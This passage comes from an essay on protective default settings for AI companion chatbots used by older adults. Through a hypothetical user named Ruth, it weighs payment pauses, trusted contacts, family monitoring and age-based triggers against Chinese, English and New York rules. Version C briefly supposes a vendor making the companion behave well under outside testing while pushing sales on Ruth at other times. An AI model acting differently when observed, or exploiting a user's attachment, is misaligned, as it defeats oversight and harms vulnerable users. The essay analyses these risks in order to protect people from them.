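| No encouragement of secrecy | Fails, because he ignores it | Helps a little, but he can hint | Helps a little |
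| Notice and deletion on sale or closure | Leaves less data for him to use after a sale | Fails | Helps only if the company is sold or closes |

In version A, the criminal uses his own software and follows none of the rules. Ruth has to notice that the call came by the wrong route, and with mild memory loss she may not. But she talks to her real companion every day, and if she mentions the payment that evening, it can start the pause and ask who suggested it. To prevent this, the criminal would have to persuade her to keep the payment secret even when the real companion asks how her day was.

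The outcome in Version B depends on how much control Ruth's nephew has. If he can change the settings but not the contact or the number for the check, the notice and the call could both reach someone other than him. If he entered his own details for everything on the first day, nearly all the defaults would fail at once. The vendor should therefore ask Ruth to confirm her choices again after a month, preferably when he isn't there, though it can't be sure whether he is.

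In version C, the vendor controls every safeguard and gains from weakening them, so someone else has to check them. Testers could pose as older users and see what the companion recommends, as the DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC did with other personas. China requires providers to assess their protections for older people and report the results to regulators when they launch a service or reach 100,000 monthly active users, among other triggers. An outside test would be more convincing than a self-assessment, although a careful vendor could still make the companion behave well during tests and use it to sell to Ruth on Sunday evening.

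### The right to make an unwise choice

Most of these defaults don't limit Ruth's freedom. They stop her companion from, for example, lying to her or pushing a product because somebody paid for the recommendation. The payment ban, the pause and the trusted contact do limit what she can do or keep private, so they need a better justification.

Adults are entitled to make bad decisions. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise choice does not by itself show that a person lacks the capacity to choose. Ruth may think $40,000 is a fair price for something her niece considers absurd. If she still thinks so after a night's sleep and a short call, the companion should drop the subject. A companion that raised it again every evening would be using her attachment to control her spending, even if the aim was to protect her.

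A pause can also protect her freedom, because it lets her decide when nobody is persuading her. This argument justifies a pause of a day or two. It weakens the longer someone else keeps her waiting, and it can't justify making her convince a relative that she has chosen well. It is also less convincing if she can't remember the decision. The companion could partly address this by recording her reasons in her own words and reading them back if the subject came up again.

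The final Chinese measures leave much of this unsettled. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), Xin Yanyan, the centre's deputy secretary-general, calls the balance between users' autonomy and necessary protection a key question that needs continued work in practice.

### Relatives who watch

Parents in China can receive summaries of how their children use a companion, block characters and limit spending. A vendor could easily offer the same controls to the families of older users, and many worried families would probably buy them. Ruth's niece could then read summaries of what Ruth had confided to her companion. The older people whom Shi and colleagues interviewed used chatbots partly to avoid embarrassment and to spare their families, so some would stop talking if they knew a relative was reading.

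A relative can also use monitoring to take control. Someone who wanted Ruth's money could collect her confused remarks and use them to argue that she needed a conservator. A message that reads only "please ring Ruth about a payment" gives them much less evidence. But it also gives an honest niece less information, and she may not realise how urgent the call is.

### Who may switch a default off

Ruth should be able to change any of the nine settings except the one that makes the companion answer honestly when someone sincerely asks whether it is human. Her nephew should not be able to change them for her, even if he pays the bill. The vendor should not offer a discount for switching a setting off, and the companion should never suggest switching one off.

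Changes that reduce protection could take effect after three days, with a notice to the user's trusted contact, while changes that increase it would take effect at once. This would stop a fraudster from getting a user to weaken the protections during a single call. Users might find the delay insulting, particularly if they have run a business. A three-day wait is still much less of a burden than a guardian or a court order, and users wouldn't have to give a reason for the change.

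If her memory loss became dementia, someone with legal authority, possibly the nephew, might have to make these choices. The vendor could require a second contact to agree before he reduced her protection, but this fails if there is no second contact or if the two are working together. In those cases, her bank and the courts offer better protection than any setting in the companion.

### Age triggers or settings for everyone

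A rule that started at 65 would be simple, but it would miss a lonely man of 58 and put a sharp 80-year-old into a special category. Age also had no association with fraud in the postal survey by DeLiema and colleagues. Brokers already use such a rule. They usually know their customers' dates of birth, and an older person who loses savings has less time to earn them back.

In *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement* (2026), the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang criticise the final measures for classifying vulnerable users by age alone. They want the category to include people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems, and they want users assessed before they start on intensely emotional features. Users could contest the result and ask a person to review it. The emergency contact would receive warnings and help with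 decisions but would not control access to the service. However, that limit is hard to reconcile with their draft clause, which would require the contact's consent before a vulnerable user could have emotional companionship.

Assessing everyone's vulnerability would also give the vendor a list of its most easily influenced customers, while a simple setting works without one. Dong and Wang would forbid the vendor from using the results to profile customers commercially or charge them different prices, but in version C, that would mean trusting the company that is already exploiting her to follow the rule.

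New York has taken the opposite approach to age with a law signed on 28 October, which restricts 12 kinds of companion feature for people under 18, including simulated emotions and flattery, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). Every user gets the child's version until the company establishes that they are an adult. Ruth would therefore be better protected from an emotionally manipulative companion before she proved her age than afterwards. But she might find the child's version cold and useless, since it would limit how the companion could use what she had confided the day before.

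The better choice is to give all adults the same protective defaults and let each person set the amount that triggers the pause. Nobody would have to prove their age or take a test, and a user who wanted less protection could choose it. China's final measures partly followed this approach by extending emergency contacts to everyone. Older users could still get extra help with the settings, such as a telephone call at set-up or a printed guide in large type.

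Universal defaults would interrupt many people who face little risk, and some would switch the defaults off without reading what they do. Vendors would also object to losing sales from younger customers. These drawbacks seem acceptable for rules such as honest disclosure and no selling, which require little of the user. The case for the pause is less clear. If most younger users turned it off out of irritation, the vendor could raise the starting limit for everyone, but that would leave more of Ruth's money exposed until somebody helped her lower the limit.
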